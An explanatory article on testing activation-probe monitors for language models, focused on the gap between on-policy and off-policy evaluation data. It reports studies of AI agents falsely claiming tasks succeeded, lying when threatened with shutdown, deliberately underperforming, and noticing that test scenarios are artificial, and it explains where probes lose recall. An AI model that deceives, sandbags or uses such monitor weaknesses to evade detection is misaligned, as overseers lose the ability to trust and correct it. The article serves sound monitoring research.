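# On-policy and off-policy evaluation of AI monitors: testing probes on text the model did not write

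## How a probe is trained, tested and scored

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and computes many intermediate numbers for each piece. A monitor is any system that flags a specified behaviour in such a model, such as lying to a user or helping with a cyberattack. Some monitors use the model's text, while a probe uses the intermediate numbers. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to tell two kinds of text apart by the numbers the model computes while processing them. Probes take very little compute to run, and Google DeepMind already uses them in Gemini, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

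Training a probe requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, and testing it requires more. There are almost no real examples of the behaviours that worry developers most, so researchers use text from other sources. Most of this text is off-policy, meaning the monitored model did not produce it in the context where the probe scores it. A response that the model did produce in that context is on-policy. Once deployed, the probe will monitor the model's own behaviour, and it is unclear how well test scores on substitute text predict its performance there.

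### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then adds another vector computed from that position alone. A token's vector after a given layer is its activation at that layer, so a response of 200 tokens has 200 activations at every layer.

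Researchers usually pick one layer to probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) chose layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, after trying several on held-out parts of the training data. Other layers can work almost as well as the best one. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) trained probes to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the source text in the prompt does not support, and reached 95% of peak performance as early as layer 4.

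In these models, later tokens cannot affect earlier activations. For example, the activation at the tenth token of a response depends only on the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response.

### The linear probe

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is an activation vector and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The number b shifts the total up or down, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given activation lies.

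To train a probe, the researcher collects activations for positive examples, where the behaviour is present, and negative examples, where it is absent. The researcher then adjusts w and b to minimise a penalty of −log p for each positive and −log(1 − p) for each negative, which penalises confident mistakes most. The monitored model stays frozen. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) found that probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best score with only 80 generated conversations, although probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed several times as many.

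The formula takes one vector but a response has many, so the researcher must decide what to use as h. CH-Wang and colleagues scored every token separately in one version of their probe, to locate the unsupported words within a sentence. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages over the whole text. Because w·h is linear, averaging the activations and then computing w·h gives the same result as computing w·h for each token and averaging, as long as σ is applied last. An attention-pooling probe learns a second vector q and uses it to take a weighted average, in which token j's weight is proportional to exp(q·h_j), so a few informative tokens can determine most of the score.

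McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention-pooling, a related weighted average and the plain mean, while a probe on the last token alone did consistently badly. In long inputs, any average dilutes a short harmful passage, so Kramár and colleagues used the highest-scoring token instead.

Any feature that separates the positives from the negatives will reduce the penalty, so w may track something other than the behaviour the researcher has in mind. McKenzie and colleagues screened their training data for giveaway words, but their probe still classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. When they deleted the word "emergency", the classification flipped.

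### Forced decoding

Researchers seldom train a probe on activations captured live. They work from stored text and recover the activations afterwards by forced decoding, also known as teacher forcing:

1. The researcher joins the prompt and a finished response into one text, with the response placed in the model's own turn of the conversation.
2. The model processes the whole text. At each position it computes activations at every layer and, at the end of the stack, a probability for every possible next token.
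3. The researcher ignores those probabilities. In ordinary generation the model would draw its next token from them; here the next token is whatever the response already contains, however improbable.
4. The researcher keeps the activations at the chosen layer for the response tokens, and the probe turns them into a score.

If the model wrote the response to that same prompt, forced decoding reproduces the activations the model had while writing, apart from rounding differences, because each activation depends only on the text up to that point. CH-Wang and colleagues used this to reconstruct activations from prompt-response pairs.

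The procedure works the same way on text that the probed model did not write. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which AI agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, under pressures that can lead them to misreport what they did. Outsiders cannot read the activations of a closed model such as Google's Gemini, so the researchers replayed Gemini's finished transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with public weights, and trained their probes on that model's activations.

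### AUROC, F1 and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A probe returns a number, so a monitor needs a threshold to decide when to raise an alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on validation data from a different distribution than the test data, with no prompt shared between the training, validation and test sets. At a given threshold, recall is the share of bad responses that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are bad. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high.

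AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, scores a probe without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

Suppose a probe for lying scores ten responses, three of which are lies.

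| Response | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | lie | 0.97 |
| B | honest | 0.91 |
| C | lie | 0.88 |
| D | lie | 0.84 |
| E | honest | 0.52 |
| F | honest | 0.41 |
| G | honest | 0.33 |
| H | honest | 0.20 |
| I | honest | 0.12 |
| J | honest | 0.05 |

Three lies and seven honest responses make 21 pairs. The lie scores higher in 19 of them, and the two exceptions are the pairs in which lies C and D score below honest response B. The AUROC is therefore 19/21, or 0.90, which most readers would consider good. To avoid any false alarms on this set, the operator has to set the threshold above 0.91, where the monitor catches only A and recall is one in three. At a threshold of 0.80, the monitor catches all three lies but raises one false alarm, a false-positive rate of 14%. Changing only the threshold raises F1 from 0.50 to 0.86.

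One high-scoring honest response caused all of the loss in recall at the strict threshold. It barely changes the AUROC, which averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would use. Strict thresholds matter because bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches half of the bad ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million responses, it flags 50 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it would flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Many researchers therefore now report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%, alongside the AUROC.

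Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims. On Gemini's transcripts, it reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (19%) at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught 57% at a 2% rate and all of them at 5%. The 19% figure somewhat overstates the probe's performance, because the researchers counted recall per run but false alarms per turn. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, an honest run of that length would have about a 15% chance of triggering at least one. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probe detects high-stakes situations rather than misbehaviour by the model, report a mean AUROC above 0.91 and recall of 43% at a 1% false-positive rate. They suggest using such a probe as a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers a further check by a more expensive monitor.

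A weakness of F1 is that it depends on how common positives are in the test set. CH-Wang and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the text and flags responses at random, at whatever rate gives the best F1 on validation data. This baseline scored 0.43 on news summaries, where 28% of the model's responses contained a hallucination, and 0.79 on a dialogue task where 70% did. Its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases. Readers therefore need to know the share of positives to judge whether an F1 of 0.8 is much better than random flagging.

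### Why real positives are scarce

All of these measures need positive examples, and models seldom produce them. Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark to provoke misleading reports, but Claude Opus 5 produced none in the 472 runs on which the benchmark's automated judge reached a verdict, and GPT-6 Astra produced 7 in 405. Other models misreported far more often, up to a quarter of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly by making plainly false claims. The researchers found only two cases of equivocation, which they define as evasive wording about a problem the agent had already seen, in about 4,080 runs across nine models. Checkervarty notes that researchers have occasionally trained a working probe on a single pair of contrasting examples. Testing a probe takes more examples, because recall measured on two positives can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

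Ordinary use yields even fewer examples of serious misconduct. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions without raising an alert at the highest severity. It raised about 1,000 at moderate severity, many of them triggered by staff trying to provoke bad behaviour. There is also a selection effect that waiting longer would not remove. A developer who had collected hundreds of cases of a model sabotaging its owner's code would retrain or withdraw the model, so the models that most need a sabotage monitor are those with no record of sabotage.

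For some behaviours, researchers cannot be sure how to label a candidate example even after they find one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive, because the label depends on what the model believes and intends. In one of their cases, Gemini was given a system prompt saying it was Qwen, another company's model, and it kept to that identity when questioned. They conclude that the prompt may have changed what the model believes about itself, so its false answer may not have been a lie.

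Researchers can make positive examples in several ways. Some write them by hand, for example code with a deliberate security hole. More often they have another model write them, which Checkervarty describes as the standard recipe. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write all their training data. Zhang and colleagues had too few real examples of concealment and equivocation, so they had Gemini 3.8 Flash write matching deceptive and honest dialogues from twelve scenario templates. Researchers can also edit existing text, changing either the response or its source. CH-Wang and colleagues used news summaries that people had altered to contradict the article, but for their dialogue task they changed the source instead. A reply calling Elvis Presley one of the most famous musicians of his century became a hallucination once the source described him as one of the least known. Researchers can also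 instruct the monitored model to lie or to play a deceptive character, or train the behaviour into a copy of it, and then record what it writes.

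## What makes a response on-policy or off-policy

When a researcher instructs a model to lie and records the lie, the lie is on-policy if the probe scores it after the same prompt that produced it, and off-policy if that prompt has been changed. The definition therefore has to specify the context as well as the model that wrote the text.

Let M be the monitored model and x the context, meaning everything that precedes the response: the system prompt, the user's messages and any earlier turns. The probability of a whole response y of n tokens is the product of the probabilities that M gives to each token in turn:

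π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A response is on-policy if it is sampled from the model's policy π(·|x) and the probe scores it in the same context x. It is off-policy if it comes from some other distribution q. The source may be a person, another model, someone who edits M's answers, or M itself in a different context x′, in which case q(y) = π(y|x′).

Sampling settings are part of the policy. To get enough faithful and hallucinated responses from Llama-2-13b, CH-Wang and colleagues sampled only from its two most likely tokens at each step. Running the same model without that limit will produce more varied responses and is, strictly speaking, using a different policy.

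The same text can be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) released 163,016 conversations labelled for whether the assistant knowingly states a falsehood, and used them to train probes on a range of open models. Of the models they probed, only Qwen3.5-122B and Nemotron-3 Super had written any of the conversations (3% and 0.7%), so the whole dataset was off-policy for the others.

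### Where the words come from

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. According to 1Cademy's *On-policy vs Off-policy*, a short entry on a study site, on-policy methods evaluate or improve the policy that makes the decisions, while off-policy methods evaluate or improve a policy other than the one that generated the data. Some off-policy methods correct for the difference by importance weighting, which counts an example more heavily if the policy of interest would produce it more often than the policy that generated the data.

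Language-model developers use the same words for training data. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that off-policy training is often supervised fine-tuning on prepared examples, which may come from a stronger "teacher" model. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own attempts and the teacher gives feedback on every token. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a remedy for the mismatch between the text a student trains on and the text it produces in use.

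Monitoring has a similar mismatch, but only the probe learns, so "on-policy" describes the data and not the learning method.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, applies the terms to lie detection. It calls detection on-policy when the detector runs on a model's own output, and off-policy when researchers specify the answer, even one the model would rarely give. This definition is looser than the one above because it does not require the context to stay the same. The team suggests that a researcher could ask a model whether it had answered as a fully informed user would expect, fill in "yes" on its behalf, and check whether the detector flags that "yes" as a lie. In March 2026 the team still considered it an open question whether such detectors were practical.

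### Author, elicitation, subject and setting

Authorship is only one way a test example can differ from deployment. Suppose the monitored model, working as an agent, tells its user that a backup succeeded, although the backup tool returned an error. It wrote the message during real work, and nobody pushed it to lie. Each row below changes one thing about this example.

| What changes | New version of the example |
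|---|---|
| Author | A researcher replaces the message with a false report that another model wrote |
| Elicitation | The system prompt threatens the model with shutdown if the backup fails, or orders it to hide errors |
| Subject | The model misreports a refund |
| Setting | A researcher invents the company, the user and the server |

Only changing the author makes the response off-policy. In the other three rows, the monitored model still writes the response, which remains on-policy as long as the probe scores it in the new context.

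The LessWrong post *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* describes an experiment in which the researcher trains GPT-4.1 to admit that an answer was wrong. In one condition the answer is the model's own mistake, and in the other it is an answer the model never gives. The question, dialogue format and phrasing are the same in both, so the conditions differ only in who wrote the answer.

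Elicitation can vary just as widely when the same model writes all the text. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open models in 12 settings, and each lie is on-policy for the model that told it. In one setting, a chess program reads that its developers will delete it if its rating rises above 1,200. In another, the user only states a wrong opinion. In a third, the system prompt tells the model to lie, which makes detection trivial for any monitor that can read the prompt. Every tested model lied in more than 76% of cases in the settings that encouraged deliberate underperformance, but in less than about 32% of cases in those that tested agreement with the user.

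Wu et al. (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for spontaneous deception in 16 models on benign prompts. Spontaneous lies are closest to what a deployed monitor has to catch, but they are harder to identify than instructed lies, where researchers at least know what the prompt asked for. Wu et al. had no ground truth and had to infer deception from statistical inconsistencies in the models' answers.

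The effect of subject matter is harder to isolate. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-13b wrote news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions, and probes trained on some of these tasks did poorly on the others. The same model wrote all the text, and no prompt asked for hallucinations. But the prompts also differed in format. The summary prompt contained no worked examples, the dialogue prompt contained two, and the restaurant prompt contained nine. The probes may have failed because of the format as much as the subject.

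Natural text can be off-policy. For the faithful examples in their edited dataset, CH-Wang and colleagues used reference texts. In the news task, these were bullet points that people had written and published alongside the articles. They are ordinary journalism, but they are off-policy for Llama-2-13b because it did not write them. A model's own answer is on-policy even when the scenario it responds to is wholly invented.

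### The four combinations of training and test data

Researchers can use either kind of response for training and either kind for testing, which gives four possible experiments.

| | Tested off-policy | Tested on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained off-policy** | How well the probe separates good from bad in substitute text | Whether what the probe learned from substitute text carries over to the model's own behaviour |
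| **Trained on-policy** | Whether a probe fitted to the model's own behaviour recognises that behaviour in text from elsewhere | How well the probe does when its training data come from the right source |

A deployed monitor scores responses in the contexts where the model wrote them. Only the experiments in the right-hand column measure performance on such responses. A researcher who draws conclusions about deployment from the left-hand column must assume that the probe treats the two kinds of text alike, which experiments in that column cannot test.

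For rare and serious misbehaviour, it is usually most useful to train off-policy and test on-policy, because a handful of real examples helps more in testing than in training. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on their mostly off-policy conversations and tested on what AI agents did in simulated workplaces. Training and testing on-policy takes far more real examples, but it shows how much performance is lost by training on off-policy data instead. CH-Wang and colleagues tested probes on a model's own news summaries. Training on the model's own summaries gave an F1 of 0.75, and training on edited summaries gave 0.66. Some of that gap may be due to the amount of training data, since they had fewer than half as many edited summaries.

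That comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does the same with eight earlier probes. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data, so the paper treats the results as comparing datasets more than probe designs.

The table doesn't show that the good and bad examples may come from different sources. In the LessWrong post *Testing few shot coup probes*, the harmless training examples were the model's own answers, while almost all the malicious ones were off-policy. A probe could separate the two groups by an authorship cue, a feature that indicates who wrote a response rather than whether it is malicious. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by adding off-policy conversations of the same type wherever they had collected a model's own lies.

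### Borderline cases

The coup-probe post also uses data with the original instruction deleted. Its author told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to answer trivia questions "confidently but INCORRECTLY" and saved the wrong answers. The author then ran the model over those answers with a different prompt, which called for a wrong answer only if the question contained a trigger phrase. The model wrote the answers, but the post correctly calls the data off-policy, because the answers were sampled from π(·|x′) and the probe scored them in x. If the original instruction had stayed in the prompt, the same answers would have been on-policy and instructed. Deleting it stops the probe from relying on the instruction, but leaves the model with a confident wrong answer and no reason for it in the prompt.

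Contexts can also change unintentionally. The agents that Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored reason in writing before they act. By default, the software that formats conversations for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 removes this reasoning from earlier steps, while the software for Kimi K3 keeps it. For the first two models, the probe therefore scores an action in a shorter context than the one in which the model chose it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that their testing software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's own messages when it reloaded saved transcripts.

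If a person types exactly what the model M would have said, the response is off-policy by origin, but forced decoding produces the same activations whoever wrote it, so the probe gives the same score. The difference appears only across many responses. A few hundred answers by one person will include some that M gives often and many that it would almost never give. If they occurred in the same proportions as M's own answers, the person's distribution q would equal M's distribution π, and there would be no difference.

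The probability of a single response is a poor test of whether it is on-policy. If M gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, even though it is typical of M. The average log-probability per token is more informative because it does not shrink with length. For very short answers, a researcher can sample repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. The honesty-training post did this with ten samples per question, which is a rough measure because an answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from ten samples about 60% of the time.

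A response from last month's version of the model is also off-policy, though perhaps only slightly. Reinforcement learning has long worked with such data, since reusing old experience is one of the main reasons to prefer off-policy methods. The lecture slides *From Policy Gradient to Actor-Critic methods* accordingly describe data as "more or less off-policy". A developer who still has both versions can measure the difference by averaging

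log π_old(y|x) − log π_new(y|x)

over responses that the old version wrote. This average estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical on the contexts tested. A small value can still be misleading. If the update trained the model to stop misreporting failed tests, most of its behaviour may be unchanged, but the old misreports are precisely the responses that the new version would no longer write.

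CH-Wang and colleagues ran Llama-2-13b's responses through the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, trained probes on the resulting activations, and found no significant difference in how well the probes detected hallucinations. For these two models, both the training and test responses were off-policy. The result shows that their activations carry information about another model's errors, but it doesn't show whether the probes would detect errors in the models' own responses.

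Some examples mix on-policy and off-policy text. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their monitor around the kind of specified answer that FAR.AI's team had proposed. Each time an agent uses a tool, they add a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. They then prefill the answer, placing it in the model's own turn as if the model had written it. The probe scores "Yes." and "No." separately, and the monitor uses the difference between the two scores. The agent's transcript is on-policy, but the answers are off-policy because the model did not generate them.

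The prefilled answers do not make the test less informative about deployment, because an operator would add the same question and the same two answers there. Only the agent's own transcript, which the operator does not control, has to resemble the transcripts in deployment.

Wang and colleagues study the reverse case, where the history is off-policy and the response is on-policy. In one type of safety test, researchers give the model a transcript in which it appears to have begun some serious misconduct, then observe whether it continues. The model's response is sampled from π(·|x), but x contains actions the model never took. Wang and colleagues had no matching transcripts written by the model itself, because serious misconduct is difficult to elicit.

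The same problem arises without prefilling when the test prompt is unnatural. Let D(x) be how often each context x occurs in deployment and T(x) how often it occurs in the test. A context and response occur together with probability D(x)·π(y|x) in deployment and T(x)·π(y|x) in an on-policy test. Sampling responses from the model reproduces π(y|x) but doesn't make T(x) match D(x). For example, the agents in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test wrote their own transcripts, but those that misbehaved were following an instruction to pursue a hidden side task.

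Smith and colleagues examined how artificial such prompts look to models, using MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know or have read. In one MASK scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in character, with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The researchers also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like these in deployment. All but Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the prompt writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. Smith and colleagues caution that a model may not consider how realistic a scenario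 is until someone asks, though they take the stage directions as a sign that Gemini treated the Secret Service scenario as fiction from the start.

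## What changes inside a model when it reads text it did not write

A probe's only input is activations, so off-policy text can mislead it only by producing different activations from those the model's own text would produce. The model computes activations from a sequence of tokens, and the same sequence produces the same activations whoever wrote it.

### The same text gives the same activations

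Forced decoding processes a whole response at once, while generation adds one token at a time and reuses stored results for the earlier ones. The calculation is the same in both. The activation at token t is

h_t = f(x, y₁, …, y_t)

where x is the context, y₁ to y_t are the response tokens so far, and f is the part of the model up to the chosen layer. The author is not an input to f, so authorship can matter in only two ways. Different authors tend to write different texts, and the context in which the probe scores a text may lack something that led the author to write it.

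The equality holds only up to rounding error, because computers store activations with limited precision and the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that in 16-bit arithmetic, generation with stored results diverges systematically from generation without them, enough to change which tokens the model produces.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether this kind of noise changes a probe's verdicts. Khatri trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then ran each probe on the same examples under different batch sizes and levels of numerical precision. The verdict changed in 0.12–0.15% of cases where two runs had generated the same tokens, and in 12.9% of cases where the tokens had diverged. In bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit format, changing only the batch size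 made two runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Researchers should therefore store the exact tokens the model generated, because generating the response again from the prompt may give a different text, even with settings that always pick the most likely token.

### The argument from intent

Researchers often distrust off-policy data because the model did not choose to misbehave in them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, apply this to lies. They suggest that internal representations may differ during on-policy deception, when the model is "actively choosing to lie rather than reproducing existing text". The full argument has four steps:

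1. When a model lies of its own accord, some internal state leads it to do so. Call this state intent.
2. Intent is present in the activations at the response tokens, where a probe could detect it.
3. When the model processes a lie from another source, intent is absent, because the model did not choose the words.
4. A probe trained on such lies therefore learns something else, such as what false statements look like, and will miss intentional lies in deployment.

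A model's activations may contain intent to deceive even when it reads a lie it did not write. If the model would have told the same lie in the same context, its activations are the same whoever wrote the text, and so is any intent they contain. The model does no extra computation to choose a token, because separate sampling software does that, and forced decoding skips only the sampling step.

Off-policy lies often appear in contexts where nothing would lead the model to lie. Suppose an agent conceals a failed backup because its system prompt threatens it with shutdown. If a researcher copies the false report into a conversation without the threat, the context no longer contains the cause of the lie, and the activations lack any internal state that depended on it. Until the first false word, the activations are those of a model that would probably have told the truth. From then on, the context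 contains a false statement to which the model had assigned a low probability.

A probe trained on such examples cannot learn to detect a motive, because the examples contain none. It may still catch motivated lies if it has learned a feature that both kinds of lie share, such as a conflict between the report and an earlier error message, but only experiments can show whether it has.

Even when the model writes the lies itself, the right cause may still be missing. In the scaling study, Hollinsworth and colleagues had models write truthful and deceptive answers to the same questions, using special prompts to induce the deception, and kept only the answers that another model had verified. They note that these data are not strictly on-policy.

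### Entropy and surprise

Even when the context stays the same, another author will usually choose different words, and some of these will be words that the monitored model considers unlikely. Two quantities describe how a text compares with a model's predictions. If the model gives probability p(v) to each possible next token v, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

and the surprise of the token w that actually comes next is

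S = −log p(w)

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and surprise measures how improbable the actual token was under the model's prediction. Both are measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.9 and "a" a probability of 0.1. The entropy is 0.33 nats. The surprise is 0.11 if "the" comes next and 2.30 if "a" does. When the model samples the next word from these probabilities, its average surprise is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.33, the same as the entropy. If another writer uses each word half the time, the average is 1.20. If the writer always uses "the", the average is only 0.11, so text the model did not write can also be less surprising than its own.

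### Lower entropy on a model's own text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) used entropy to test whether models treat their own text differently. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses, which is close to certainty, and 1.74 nats on web pages, which is equivalent to a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. Authorship explains only part of this gap, because the web pages were also a different kind of text and had no chat formatting.

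A better-controlled experiment used five models trained to act as assistants, called instruct models: Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. All five answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. G. and Lindsey then ran every model on every set of answers, always placing the answer in the assistant's turn. Each model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If one model had written more predictable prose than the others, its answers would have produced the lowest entropy in all five models.

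The paper's abstract reports that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes. But in the paper's comparison of four size classes, with two or three models in each, G. and Lindsey found almost no difference at about 2 billion parameters. The difference grew with size and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Researchers who look for authorship effects in small models may therefore miss them.

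The difference also depends on post-training, the training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. G. and Lindsey compared four checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions.

| Checkpoint | Entropy on own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
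| After preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without chat formatting |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | The same pattern, with a larger gap |

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation usually train a model on prepared text, so the model does not seem to need training on its own output to develop the effect. G. and Lindsey call this surprising and cannot fully explain it.

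### Role, persona and plan

A text's position in the chat format affects the model separately from who wrote the text. In the same study, Llama's entropy was lower when a text was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) isolated the effect of position by putting identical messages in the assistant's turn, the user's turn and the system prompt. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. When asked who had written the message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others.

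The words were the same every time, so these models were responding to the text's position, not its author. A prefilled response gets the same internal mark as one the model generated. If a dataset places every response in the assistant's turn, a probe cannot use this mark to distinguish the model's own responses from those written by others.

Changing the system prompt can have much the same effect as changing the author. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, playing a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant, what it thinks about when it looks at the stars. G. then ran the model over each answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that only called it a helpful assistant. Over roughly the first 20 tokens, the model's average surprise was two to three times as high with the generic prompt. The gap narrowed as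 the answer went on and the earlier words made the character clear.

Researchers create the same mismatch when they tell a model to lie and then run the probe on the saved lie without the instruction. If lies follow the same pattern as the role-played answers, the beginning of the response will differ most from what the model would have written without the instruction. A probe that averages over a long response would then be less affected than one that relies on the opening.

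A prefill can also conflict with a topic the model had already settled on. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Llama's instruct version repeated the same few topics far more often than the base version did, which suggests that it settles on a topic before writing the first word. G. and Lindsey then took a short opening that the model had written for a specific prompt, such as "Haggis is" for a request to describe haggis, and placed it after the open prompt. The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the opening followed its original prompt. This happened for all eight topics in the instruct version, but the effect was reversed in the base version.

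The argument from intent depends on this kind of difference. The model had written the opening words itself, but the new prompt did not contain what had led the model to write them. However, choosing a food is much simpler than deciding to deceive, and G. and Lindsey did not test lies.

### The same quantity in different directions

Entropy is calculated from the model's output, but a probe works on the activations that come before that output. To see how the activations represent entropy and surprise, G. and Lindsey sorted Llama's layer 21 activations by each quantity and averaged them within bands of similar values. As entropy rises, the averages trace a curve through activation space. The base model's curves on web text ran nearly perpendicular to the instruct model's curves on its own chat responses.

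That comparison changes the model, the format and the authorship at once. In a control, the researchers used only the instruct model and kept the chat format. They compared conversations in which the instruct model had written the assistant's turns with conversations in which Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct had written them, and the directions were still nearly perpendicular.

If a linear probe's direction w tracks entropy in one kind of text, but the model represents entropy along a perpendicular direction in another, the probe's score will barely change as entropy rises in the second kind. This study did not test whether representations of lying or hallucination rotate in the same way. The control also could not change the author without changing the words, and a 3-billion-parameter model probably writes weaker answers than a 70-billion-parameter one, so some of the rotation may reflect the text's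 quality or style rather than who wrote it.

G. and Lindsey next tested which of these representations affect the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Steering towards high surprise raised output entropy, and steering towards low surprise reduced it, by roughly as much as the difference between the bands. Steering along the entropy curve over a range of 0.93 nats changed output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. Llama's internal representation of surprise therefore helps determine how uncertain its next prediction is, while its representation of entropy appears to have little influence. A probe can use either one, because it only needs a direction that correlates with the label, whether or not that direction affects the output.

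Surprise explains only part of the effect. When G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed context, a more surprising token led to higher entropy at the next position, about equally strongly in the base and instruct models. But in the chat format, entropy fell even when the new token was exactly as surprising as expected. They could not identify what else causes the drop. They also tested mainly older models on simple questions, and do not know what happens in agent transcripts, where the model's own words alternate with files and tool output.

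### Whether models can report that text is not theirs

A model's activations could carry information about who wrote a text even if the model could not report it. The evidence on whether models can recognize their own text is mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies in which models did so at above-chance rates and another in which ten models rarely beat chance.

In G.'s tests, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claimed its own one-sentence news summaries with a probability of about 0.85 and rejected most human ones. It claimed summaries by its base version about as confidently, so it may have been judging whether it could have written a text. It also rejected famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, although it predicted them with very low entropy, so low entropy alone is not enough for the model to claim a text.

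G. and Lindsey found that reports of this kind use a separate mechanism. They told Llama that the start of its answer might have been prefilled, and asked after the answer whether it had been. They then replaced the model's stored results for the user's question with those for a different question. For example, when Llama had freely chosen a food, they swapped in the stored results for a request to describe haggis. For all eight topics, this could make Llama report a prefill that had not happened. When the answer really had been prefilled, the reverse swap lowered the probability of reporting it to below 0.01 in four of the five topics tested.

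The swap worked even after the answer was complete, which suggests that Llama compares its plan with its answer only when it has to give a verdict. If so, a probe that scores only the response tokens could not use the result. The part of the swap along the entropy and surprise directions did not affect the verdict.

### Prefill awareness in newer models

Wang and colleagues tested more recent models and distinguished detecting a prefill from resisting one. A model detects a prefill if, when asked, it says that it did not write all of its side of the conversation. It resists a prefill if its final answer differs from the position in the inserted text. A model could resist because it disagrees with that position, without any awareness of tampering.

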